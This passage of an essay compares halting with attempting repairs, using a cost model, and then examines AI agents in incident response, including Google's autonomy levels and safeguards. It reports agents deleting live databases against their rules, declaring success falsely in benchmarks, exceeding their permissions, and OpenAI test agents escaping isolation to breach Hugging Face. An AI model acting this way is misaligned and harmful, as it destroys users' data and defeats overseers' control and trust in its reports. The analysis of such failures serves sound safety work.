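Even when the evidence is safe, NIST advises responders to check backups for signs of tampering before restoring from them, and to remove the root causes of the incident before the restored system goes live. This reverses the usual order of the mitigate-first rule. The old version normally works after a bad release, even if nobody has found the faulty line of code, but a system restored after a break-in may still have the weakness that let the intruder in, and the intruder can use it again. The extra checks prolong the outage, so an organisation such as a hospital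 may have to restore its essential services first and leave the others off until the checks are done.

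## Weighing the two rules

Someone who finds a fault can halt and wait for help, or try a repair first. A few rough numbers are enough to compare the two choices. The model here is invented and much simpler than any real factory or website. In it, the fault is real, the system has a safe state, and the helper always fixes the problem.

### What each choice costs

The table gives the model's nine inputs, in pounds and minutes, for a badly fitting clip on a car door and for a website that is already down.

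| Symbol | Meaning | Car door | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Cost of stopping and restarting | 50 | 0 |
| s | Loss per minute while halted | 100 | 1,000 |
| a | Minutes until help arrives | 0.5 | 10 |
| f | Minutes the repair takes with help | 1.5 | 50 |
| m | Minutes one's own repair takes | 2 | 5 |
| d | Harm per minute during one's own repair | 80 | 1,000 |
| q | Chance that one's own repair works | 0.7 | 0.8 |
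| D | Added damage if it fails | 500 | 10,000 |
| R | Expected cost of recurrence and lost evidence | 100 | 2,000 |

A halt costs K once, plus s for every minute until the helper has arrived and finished the repair:

Cost of halting = K + s(a + f)

If the person tries a repair first, the fault goes on doing harm for m minutes. The repair fails with a chance of 1 − q. It then adds the damage D, and the work has to halt after all. R applies because a quick repair can leave the cause in place or destroy the evidence of it. The total is:

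Cost of repairing first = dm + (1 − q)(D + K + s(a + f)) + R

On an assembly line, d and D come mostly from letting the product move on. *Assembly line balancing considering stochastic task times and production defects* (2025) links this to wasted work and harder repairs.

The cost of halting appears in both formulas, because a failed repair ends in a halt. Subtracting the shared part from each leaves a simple test. Halt when:

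q(K + s(a + f)) < dm + (1 − q)D + R

The left side is the loss a halt would cause, multiplied by the chance that a repair makes the halt unnecessary. This is the loss that attempting the repair can be expected to prevent. The right side is the expected loss from the attempt itself, made up of harm while it lasts, damage if it fails, and problems it causes later.

### A car door and a website

For the car door, halting costs £50 + £100 × 2, or £250. Repairing first costs £485, made up of £160 for two minutes of harm, £225 for the three-in-ten chance of failure, and £100 for recurrence and lost evidence. The worker should therefore halt.

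The website is already down, so there is nothing left to stop and K is zero. "Halting" here means leaving the site down for the hour it takes a specialist to arrive and fix it, which costs £60,000. Trying a five-minute rollback costs £21,000, made up of £5,000 in harm during the attempt, £14,000 for the chance that it fails and £2,000 for R. The engineer should try the rollback because it costs less.

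The next table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the decision.

| Number changed | Car door: repair first if it is | Website: wait for help if it is |
|---|---|---|
| K | above about £386 | no value |
| s | above about £268 | below about £188 |
| a | above about 3.9 minutes | no value |
| f | above about 4.9 minutes | below 1.25 minutes |
| m | no value | above 44 minutes |
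| d | no value | above £8,800 |
| q | no value | below about 0.24 |
| D | no value | above £205,000 |
| R | no value | above £41,000 |

In the car door example, the only numbers that can reverse the decision on their own are the four that make up the cost of a halt. Even if the worker were certain of fixing the clip, repairing first would cost £260, compared with £250 for a halt. The difference is small enough that two changes together can reverse the decision. If she is 95 per cent sure of the repair and the clip is a one-off fault that no one would learn anything from, repairing first costs about £198, and she should push the clip into place.

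The limit on *a* shows why Harada didn't want team leaders to have regular production work. If the leader needs more than four minutes to get away from another job, the worker does better to try the repair herself. With Toyota's fixed-position stop, a halt loses less production than in the model, because the line keeps moving while the leader walks over.

At the website, the engineer should try the rollback even if it has only a one-in-three chance of working. The specialist's 50 minutes of work matter far more than the ten minutes of waiting. In practice s and d would change together, because customers get nothing from the site whether the engineer is waiting or repairing. If both fell below about £93 a minute, as they might for a little-used site at night, waiting would be cheaper.

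The added damage D would have to be about twenty times larger to reverse the decision. A rollback rarely does that much harm, but a command that deletes data can, as one did at GitLab.

Knight Capital also ran an online system, but halting it would have cost less than leaving it running. Its router lost about $10 million a minute while it was trading. Disconnecting the router would have ended most of the harm, leaving Knight with only what unfilled customer orders cost a broker. Waiting for help is more expensive at the website because the site is already down.

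### Calling for help and repairing meanwhile

The worker and the engineer can also signal immediately and attempt the repair while help is on the way. Suppose the engineer's rollback takes five minutes and fails, and the specialist needs ten minutes to arrive. If he called her before starting, he waits another five minutes, instead of the ten he would wait if he called her only after it failed. If help takes a minutes to arrive and the repair attempt takes m, signaling first cuts the wait after a failed attempt from a to a − m, or to zero if m is at least a.

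This saves time only when the repair fails. Signalling therefore beats silent repair when:

Cost of the call < (1 − q) × s × (a or m, whichever is smaller)

For the website, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 1,000 × 5, or £1,000. Only one call in five is needed, but that call saves five minutes, worth £5,000. The engineer should call unless disturbing the specialist costs more than £1,000 each time. If the rollback worked 99 times in 100, the call would be worth only £50, and he could let her sleep and send a report in the morning.

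At the car door, an early call shortens the wait by only half a minute, which saves £15. It also tells the leader about the clip, so somebody can check the rest of the box. If that halves R, the call saves another £50. Calling while repairing then costs £420 plus the cost of the call, which is better than silent repair but still worse than a halt. The model slightly overstates the cost of this choice, because a real leader who arrived after thirty seconds would help with the clip instead of watching for another minute and a half.

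A call takes the helper away from other work. Earlier studies reviewed in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* fairly consistently found that interruptions harm the task they interrupt, and that people sometimes forget to return to it. Staff in intensive care and emergency medicine face up to 23 interruptions an hour.

The harm done by interrupting a helper depends on what the helper was doing. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* describes how a radiologist who returns to a half-read scan must either start again and lose time, or carry on from where she thinks she stopped and perhaps miss something. In a laboratory experiment, *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found that people took 639 milliseconds to resume a task when interrupted before its third step, compared with 485 before its second. The interruption's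 length made no significant difference. These delays are tiny, but they suggest that even a brief call slows the helper, and that its timing matters.

Interrupting a team leader who has no station of his own disrupts little other work, which helps explain how Georgetown's workers can call 2,000 times a week. Radiologists have their own cases to read, so calling them that often would seriously disrupt their department. Research on AI agents has produced similar thresholds for asking. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent hands over sooner when its helper is reliable and errors are serious. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent makes more attempts of its own as asking becomes more burdensome.

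A false alarm costs more if it stops the work. Suppose the worker isn't sure the clip is faulty, and the leader restarts the line immediately if it turns out to be sound. The needless halt costs £50 for stopping and restarting and £50 for the half-minute wait. A halt over a real fault saves £235 compared with repairing first. If trying to repair a sound clip costs nothing, the worker should halt the line whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 30 per cent. At Toyota the leader can usually cancel a false alarm before the line stops, so workers can call the leader on much weaker suspicions.

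Not every process allows that. *A generalized economic model for joint determination of production run* notes that many machines have to be shut down while people look for a cause, even though the alarm is sometimes false. Its model therefore includes the cost of stopping after false alarms as well as true ones.

### Published models of stopping a line

Li and Blumenfeld (2005), two General Motors researchers, used a much more detailed model in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* to calculate how many good products a line with andon makes. They found that stopping the line to solve problems produces more good products when repairs are short. This agrees with the car-door example, where a long enough repair reverses the decision.

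*An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing* (Shin and Min, 1995) compared stopping the line for repairs with scrapping defective items or sending them to a separate repair station. Its calculations favoured stopping in just-in-time factories. *On the effectiveness of on‐line repair policy* (Shin and Min, 2001) based its comparison on the costs of poor quality and again found substantial savings. The alternative in both papers is repair after the product has left the line, as Georgetown did with its defective seats. A worker who fixes the clip at her own station avoids much of that cost, so these results aren't evidence against doing so.

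Other models concern control charts, on which a factory plots measurements from a process and looks for a cause when they fall outside set limits. The factory can stop production during the search or keep going. *Economic Design of Moving Average Control Chart* (Patil and Rattihalli, 2009) includes an example in which stopping reduced losses by about 30 per cent.

*Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, Kim's 2005 MIT thesis, gives more reason for caution. It distinguishes random faults from persistent ones. A random fault, such as a flaw in one piece of metal, spoils one part and doesn't affect the next. A persistent fault, such as a broken tool, spoils every part until someone repairs the machine. Stopping the line prevents more bad parts when the fault is persistent, but only loses production when it is random.

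Most machines have both kinds of fault, and a single bad part often doesn't reveal which one has occurred. Kim modelled two machines with a buffer between them and compared stopping at the first bad part with stopping only after two in a row, measured by the number of good parts the line made in a given time. With Kim's basic figures, stopping at the first bad part was better only if a machine in good order made at least about 997 good parts in every 1,000. Quick repairs and frequent persistent faults also favoured stopping at the first bad part.

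A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose a stop takes as long as making five parts, and a persistent fault occurs once in every 100 parts. Waiting for a second bad part before stopping produces one extra bad part for each persistent fault. Stopping at the first bad part loses five parts' worth of production for each random fault. The two policies lose the same amount when there is one random fault for every five persistent ones, or one in every 500 parts. That is a yield of 99.8 per cent, close to Kim's figure.

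Toyota's standard for its processes implies a yield above 99.99 per cent, and Kim concludes that stopping at the first bad part is probably close to the best policy at that yield. But Kim assumes perfectly reliable inspection and considers only two of many possible policies. A factory might do better to stop after, say, two bad parts in the last ten.

Kim also treats the yield of a machine in good order as fixed, but stopping can raise it. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes a maker of electronic components whose machines stopped only after about ten bad parts in a row. When managers considered stopping at every defect, the maintenance team said production would come to a standstill. The manager in charge of introducing Toyota-style methods tried this on just three machines for a week, with the maintenance team working on nothing else. The team fixed obvious problems that people had overlooked,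 then harder ones, and the trial reportedly worked very well. On Kim's figures, the plant may have been right not to stop at every defect, but its policy also allowed repairable faults to be ignored. The trial was also much easier than stopping at every defect across a whole plant, because the maintenance team had only three machines to look after.

The production lost to a halt also depends on the line's design. Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, an MIT teaching case drawn from a 1998 thesis, models a car plant with 33 workstations in each section and room for 15 cars in each buffer. A section completes an average of 550 jobs before an andon call stops it. With these figures, the last section has no cars to work on 8 per cent of the time, so the plant produces 92 per cent of the time.

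Each car takes 103 seconds in the later section, so a full buffer lasts about 26 minutes, much longer than the ten minutes Liker and Meier give for Toyota. The earlier section needs only 100 seconds per car, so it gains three seconds on each one and makes up a three-minute halt after sixty cars. Buffers and spare speed therefore reduce s, perhaps almost to nothing for a short halt, but the plant has to pay for the floor space, the conveyor and the extra capacity.

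The figure of 550 jobs comes from Toyota's data, and Flinchbaugh asks students whether it is fair to use it for another car maker. A plant that copied the layout but stopped five times as often would probably fall well short of 92 per cent. Planners can allow for stops when they divide the work between stations. *A Cost-Based Methodology for Stochastic Line Balancing with Intermittent Line Stoppages* did this for a line that halts whenever any station overruns its time. In most cases it examined, the resulting plans cost less than plans that ignored variation in job times.

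### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows q exactly during an incident, but sometimes a rough estimate will do. An engineer who puts the rollback's chance of success anywhere between 40 and 90 per cent doesn't need a more precise figure, because any chance above about 24 per cent is good enough. If the costs are closer, a poor estimate can lead to the wrong choice, so records from drills become more valuable.

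D is harder to estimate because people base their estimates on the dangers they know about. GitLab's engineers, for example, didn't know that they had no daily backups. Reducing D, for instance by renaming a folder instead of deleting it, can be easier than estimating it.

The model also treats s and d as constant. If they change during a halt, as s does when a waterworks' tanks run low, the operator has to repeat the calculation.

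Companies tend to take s and d from their own accounts, which omit harm to other people. When a pharmacy's website goes down, the pharmacy loses some sales, but a customer may go without medicine. Counting the customer's loss strengthens the case for a quick repair. If the repair could expose patients' records, counting that harm raises D and may favour waiting.

Some harms should not be judged by their average cost. If someone values a death at £10 million, a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one adds only £1,000 to the expected cost of a repair, and a large enough saving would justify the risk. Automatic shutdowns at chemical plants spare operators from weighing a risk of death against a saving under pressure.

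The person who decides may also bear few of the costs in the formula. When the worker halts the line over a bad clip, the factory saves £235, but she receives none of it and may face an irritated supervisor. Graban argues in Lean Blog that it is then rational for her to stay silent, because of what she stands to gain or lose rather than because of the workplace culture.

Managers can change what she stands to lose. Graban's examples include a supervisor who arrives without looking annoyed, a team that treats a false alarm as a good catch, and a shift leader who tells the morning meeting how someone's hunch once stopped a bad batch from shipping. He thinks the worker's reputation depends on what the supervisor does in the first ten seconds. The on-call engineer has a similar problem when he has to wake a colleague at three in the morning for the sake of customers he will never meet, because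 the colleague may resent it.

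## AI agents that meet a fault they did not cause

At Google, an AI agent named AI Operator now responds to some alerts before any engineer does, and it calls a person when it needs approval or can't find the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the agent and the rules that limit it. They are preparing for programmers with AI tools to make about four times as many software changes, and most incidents begin with a change.

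The agent starts work after a release has gone wrong or a machine has failed, when customers are already getting errors. Google has to decide how much the agent may do before a person looks at its plan.

### Who approves and who acts

Google uses five levels of autonomy, L0 to L4. Software watches for trouble at every level, and the table shows who does the rest.

| Level | Investigates | Approves an action | Carries it out | Handles problems that take several steps |
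|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Suppose an agent is on call for the online shop when the new checkout page starts rejecting payments. At L1 it tells the engineer that the release is the likely cause, and he rolls it back himself. At L2 it prepares the rollback and waits for his approval. At L3 it restores the old page without asking, and he usually gets a notice. At L4 it would also handle a failed rollback by trying other remedies, and undoing any that made things worse, until the shop worked normally.

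AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical step because at L3 nobody checks an action before it takes effect. An agent must pass a test before it can make that move. Google compares the agent's answers with the mitigations engineers have confirmed for recent incidents. An answer is correct only if it matches exactly, down to the program and version to roll back, so "roll back the release" is too vague. An agent that passes gets authority only over specific kinds of incident with clear limits.

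Microsoft's cloud network has a similar ladder. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how an agent that fails too often on one category of incident automatically drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Being able to lower an agent's level matters because live systems keep changing, and an agent that handled earlier failures well may handle new ones poorly.

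### Limits on each action

Even an agent with a good record can choose a harmful action, so AI Operator can't change Google's live systems directly. It sends each request to a separate control system, Actus, which checks that the request concerns an open incident and doesn't clash with other work in progress. Actus then does a dry run, which predicts what the action would do without changing anything.

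Actus also considers what else is happening at the time. Draining a site may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the region's busiest hour. If the risk looks high, Actus lowers an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer. Similarly, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) note in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* that a rollback is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration.

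Other safeguards limit the damage if a bad action passes these checks. Rate limits keep an agent from repeating a mistake hundreds of times in a minute. Engineers must be able to interrupt any action, and a "Red Button" lets them pause everything the agents are doing, block new actions or withdraw L3 permission from every agent at once. Each agent has its own identity and gets only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. It can't use a developer's broad access, and the records show whether an agent or a person made each change.

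In the cost model, q is the chance that a repair works and D is the damage if it fails. Google uses tests to estimate q and safeguards to limit D. It lets an agent act alone only where it has evidence that q is high and D is small. Malesevic and Heiser add that each agent must have an automated or manual backup in case it breaks down. They see no need to replace ordinary automation that already works.

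The scheme still relies on people for the hardest cases, and those people may get less practice. Google considers it counterproductive to preserve manual skills for routine mitigations and wants its engineers to design safeguards instead. But an engineer who approves an L2 plan, or takes over when the agent gives up, has to judge an unfamiliar failure under pressure. If agents handle all the ordinary incidents, new engineers will have fewer chances to learn to do this.

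### Restoring service first, after a quick diagnosis

Google still mitigates first when an agent helps. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas list the same stages as before: alert, mitigation, root cause, and postmortem. Their agent works in an engineer's command window and chooses from a closed list of generic mitigations, such as a restart, a rollback, or a drain. Each mitigation comes with instructions for checking whether it worked, or for undoing it.

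AI Operator nevertheless looks for the root cause before it chooses a mitigation. This seems to contradict Google's advice to its human engineers, but an agent can search logs, measurements and recent changes all at once. Google gives a related system about two minutes to add such information to alerts. At the online shop, where 60 payments fail every hour, two would fail in that time. If AI Operator can't find the cause, it hands the incident and its notes to an engineer, who then doesn't have to start again.

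Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which the agent proposes restarting a service and an engineer, Ramón, approves. The restart fails. The agent then notices that Ramón's service is the only one failing in its group of machines, which suggests that the fault is in the service's own code or configuration. In under two minutes it finds an error in a recent configuration change, and at Ramón's request it writes a fix that reverses the change.

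The demonstration promotes a Google product, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent works, but it does show why Google gives the agent more than one remedy. A restart doesn't correct a bad configuration, so the agent might have done better to suspect the recent change from the start, as Hochstein and his colleagues do.

Rollbacks may also become less useful as AI speeds up programming, because each one could undo dozens of newer changes, including security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore want more feature flags, and want agents to write small fixes quickly. Engineers in the two Microsoft studies seldom resolved an incident by fixing code. An agent may write a fix in minutes, but someone or something still has to test it before customers depend on it.

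### How well agents repair live systems

Google's published gains come from L1 tools, which leave the decision to people. Suggesting a likely cause to the engineer cut the average time to mitigation by 10 per cent in a controlled comparison. Dashboards that gather the evidence cut that time by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google gives no success rate for it.

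Malik reports that Microsoft's agents resolve more than 90 per cent of well-understood network failures without human help, and take unnecessary action in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. He works on the network, gives few absolute numbers and counts only the categories of failure that the agents support. The figures are plausible for familiar faults, but they are weak evidence of how the agents would handle unfamiliar ones.

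*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faults planted in running software. Its 20 tasks used three applications: a shop system, a business management system and an imitation of the messaging service Slack. The agent had one hour to find the fault, repair it and declare the job finished, while simulated users kept sending requests.

A program then monitored the system for three minutes. To pass, the agent had to return speed and error rates to normal, and the repair had to hold after a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. The agent also had to leave protected data intact and stay within its permissions.

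Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models, using various settings for how long each model reasons. The best combination of model and setting, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time (they round this to 65 in their conclusion). About 35 per cent of all trials passed. The types of failure overlap, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What went wrong | Share of failed trials, per cent |
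|---|---|
| The planted fault or the damage it had done was still there | 42 |
| The repair did not last | 40 |
| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 39 |
| The agent changed something outside its permissions | 23 |
| The agent never declared the job finished | 16 |

Agents took their first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55 per cent of the trials with usable records, they carried out every step of the reference repair, but 41 per cent of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent finished before the service had fully recovered, for instance while it still had a backlog of old requests. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often by making further changes. Some agents set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

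Longer reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled. Waiting and checking under normal traffic would address some of these failures better. AI Operator already waits for a set time after each mitigation to check whether the alert has cleared.

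A false report of success can do more harm than the failed repair. On the tasks with several planted faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 trials and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. An engineer who receives such a report at three in the morning will probably go back to sleep, whereas a report that the agent had fixed one fault but errors were continuing would have kept the engineer working.

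Fu and colleagues demand more of an agent than the mitigate-first rule does. They count it as a failure if an agent disables traffic to relieve a system, although Google recommends dropping traffic in some emergencies. They also give no credit for calling an engineer, and every task contains a fault, so they don't test whether an agent can recognise when to leave a system alone. The scores may not carry over to other systems, because there are only 20 tasks and 13 of them use the Slack imitation. The scores are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they would fail at an ordinary rollback.

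The cost model gives a rough idea of what such scores would mean. If the website is already down, an engineer with an 80 per cent chance of success should attempt the repair unless failure would add more than £205,000 of damage. For an agent with a 64 per cent chance, the limit is about £87,000, and at 35 per cent it is about £22,000. Even a mediocre agent is therefore worth trying on a website that is already down if its mistakes would do little damage, so limiting what it can do matters more than raising its test score by a few points.

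### Following a prepared remedy

Diagnosing a fault correctly doesn't guarantee a suitable repair. Fu and colleagues cite a test of AI models in which 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action. In another test they cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of database faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9 per cent.

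*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) measured how much agents gain from having a remedy in advance. Its rules, written in ordinary language, state when to check for trouble, what counts as an incident and how to respond. Under one such rule, an agent that pours coffee onto a television in a simulated home should switch the television off and then clean up the spill. The agent then abandons its original task.

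The researchers removed the written remedies from some runs, so the agent had to devise its own. The share of remedies that succeeded fell from 92.3 to 81.0 per cent in the simulated home, and from 97.7 to 76.6 per cent for an agent that used a web browser. The agents also took roughly 30 per cent longer to respond.

The browser results come from fewer than 50 incidents, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The agents had also caused these incidents themselves, but an agent that meets somebody else's fault has the same difficulty devising a remedy. The results therefore support Google's decision to offer agents a closed list.

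Someone still has to write good remedies. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write the rules, and some rules told the agent to restore a deleted file, which was impossible. An engineer reviewing the list beforehand could remove such a rule, so that the agent doesn't lose time discovering the problem during an incident.

### What engineers want agents to do

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft in July 2025. The 101 who gave substantial answers about running live systems were keen for help with diagnosis. About 41 per cent wanted a tool that collects logs, recent changes and similar past incidents when an alert arrives, so that engineers can spend that time on judgement.

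These respondents did not want agents to change live systems without supervision, and they ruled out automatic rollbacks too. One wrote of AI, "It does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert." This amounts to L1. Many respondents would perhaps accept L2, where an engineer still approves every action, but AI Operator's L3 work on minor incidents goes further than they wanted.

The respondents may have been too cautious. A rollback that has worked a hundred times is fairly safe, and customers keep getting errors during a ten-minute wait for approval. The answers also date from July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that better models would change these preferences much, because developers cared about who was accountable for the result and set limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. An engineer can learn from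 Google's tests that an agent is reliable, but the tests don't determine who is accountable for the outage when the agent is wrong.

### PocketOS and the deleted database

An agent can also meet a fault when there is no incident. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Crane, published the next day.

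The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service where developers test changes before customers see them. It found a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected.

The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To delete the volume, it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also be used to delete storage.

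The agent sent Railway a single command, which Railway's system ran without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Crane says the database and the backups kept with it were gone in nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could use, but that was three months old and lacked every booking and customer added since.

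When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The guess fits what happened, but the model wrote this explanation afterwards, so it isn't a reliable record of why the agent acted. It is clearer that the written rule didn't prevent the deletion.

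The agent could have stopped, left everything as it was, and asked Crane what to do. At worst, the task would have waited until he replied. Customers don't use a staging environment, so the credential mismatch wasn't affecting them. The agent had no reason to hurry under the mitigate-first rule either, because the mismatch was a defect and there was no incident to mitigate.

Suppose the wait had lasted an hour and cost £60 of a developer's time, while deleting the wrong volume would do £100,000 of damage. Even if a correct deletion did no harm, going ahead would be cheaper on average only if the agent was right more than about 9,994 times in 10,000. To avoid the nuisance of stopping at every small obstacle, a coding agent could keep working on harmless steps and ask only before it deletes something.

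Several of Google's safeguards might have stopped this deletion. Actus would have found no open incident to justify the action, and a dry run might have shown that the volume held live data. Such checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the agent used a programming interface without that delay.

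Another Railway customer had run into this difference before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, the customer asks to have a volume restored that was deleted eleven days earlier, on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that deletions through that interface are immediate and permanent.

Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS got back. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that Railway recovered the database and the customer has "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message saying that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*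 also reports an eventual recovery.

By contrast, Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in its incident monitor, also lists significant data loss. Both may describe the days before Railway found the data. A full recovery seems more likely, since Crane confirmed that Railway had the data, and he had no obvious reason to flatter a company he had just criticised in public.

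Railway and Crane also disagree about the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Crane thought the backups had vanished with the volume, whereas Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster copies elsewhere and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane evidently couldn't reach those copies himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data.

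Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface too. The delay would have let Crane undo the agent's command that afternoon if he had noticed it in time. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

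## AI agents that have caused the fault themselves

The PocketOS agent tried to fix a login mismatch that it hadn't caused, and nine seconds later it had created a much worse fault. An agent that has just deleted the wrong thing can either stop and leave everything as it is or try to repair the damage. An assembly worker who cracks a trim panel and an engineer whose release breaks the checkout page have the same choice.

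| Condition | Assembly worker | On-call engineer | AI agent after its own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the work halt safely? | Yes, at the end of the cycle | Halting doesn't help if the service is already down | Usually, except when it runs a live service |
| Does harm grow meanwhile? | Hardly, once the line stops | Yes, every minute | Rarely after a deletion, quickly on a live service |
| How soon can a person respond? | Within seconds | Specialists take minutes | From seconds to a whole night |
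| Is there a tested way back? | Yes, a new panel | Often, if the team has practised | Sometimes, but people often assume one |
| How well does the responder know the system? | Very well | Well, with gaps | Broad general knowledge, little of this system |
| Did the responder cause the fault? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| How fast does it act, and in how many copies? | One job a minute, alone | A few commands a minute, alone | Up to hundreds of files a second, sometimes in many copies |
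| Will it remember the event? | Yes | Yes, and the team writes a postmortem | Only if something saves a record |

### Halting, waiting and finding a way back

Most agents can halt more easily than a factory can. An agent that edits files can stop safely by not issuing its next command, and a deleted table doesn't get worse while the agent waits. Waiting may even help recovery, because many disks keep the contents of a deleted file until something writes over them.

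But some actions an agent starts continue after the agent stops. A cleanup script keeps deleting until someone ends it, and a mistaken payment goes through whatever the agent does next. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Technicians already on the road would not be called back just because the bot was stopped.

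How long an agent waits for help depends on where it works. The user can answer within a minute during a coding session, but is asleep during an overnight task. A live service usually has an engineer on call, though its customers suffer until somebody acts. If an agent's new configuration has taken an online shop down, the agent should restore the old configuration, as far as its autonomy permits.

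People often overestimate how easily they can reverse an agent's action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act unsupervised. Someone must also have saved the earlier state, given the agent authority to restore it, and verified that restoring it succeeds without destroying later work. The agent also can't reverse effects outside the system. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, restoring a programmer's file doesn't retract a release that has already gone out.

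Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs two websites, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up some duplicate resources. The agent destroyed the setup of both sites, including two and a half years of records and the database snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day, using a method Grigorev hadn't planned on.

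Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Among the cases where they could tell how recovery went, 40 per cent involved permanent harm, 29 per cent took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse.

### Knowing the system, and having broken it

A worker at Toyota has fitted the same panel thousands of times. An AI agent may know more about databases in general than anyone at the company using it, but may have first seen this one ten minutes ago. It may not know that a folder in the test area leads to the live files.

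An agent that caused the fault has the advantage of a record of the exact command it ran, which is better evidence than the timing that Hochstein and his colleagues rely on. But the belief that led to the error can also lead to mistakes in the repair. An agent that mistook a live database for a test copy and wiped it may still think it was a test copy when it starts to rebuild.

An agent's attempt to repair a mistake can cause all the damage. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported on a user who had asked the Anthropic model for a backup. The agent apparently concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong folder. It then deleted what it took for the stray copy, which was actually the user's profile folder, with all his files. By his account, the agent then wrote, "Sorry, typo." The story rests on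 one Reddit post. If it is accurate, the agent had not misplaced the backup, and doing so would only have wasted some disk space.

Unlike an assembly-line worker, an agent can also work in many copies, so stopping one may not stop the rest. According to Perez, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

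Agents can also lose information they need. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's working context, often because the software had condensed a long session. An account of an error can disappear in the same way. A worker on the line will remember the next day that a batch of clips was bad, but an agent starting a new session may repeat the command that caused the fault unless a record of the error was kept outside the earlier session.

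### What three agents did after deleting data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from plain-language requests. Although Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted the deletion when questioned, so Lemkin apparently noticed the loss before the agent reported it.

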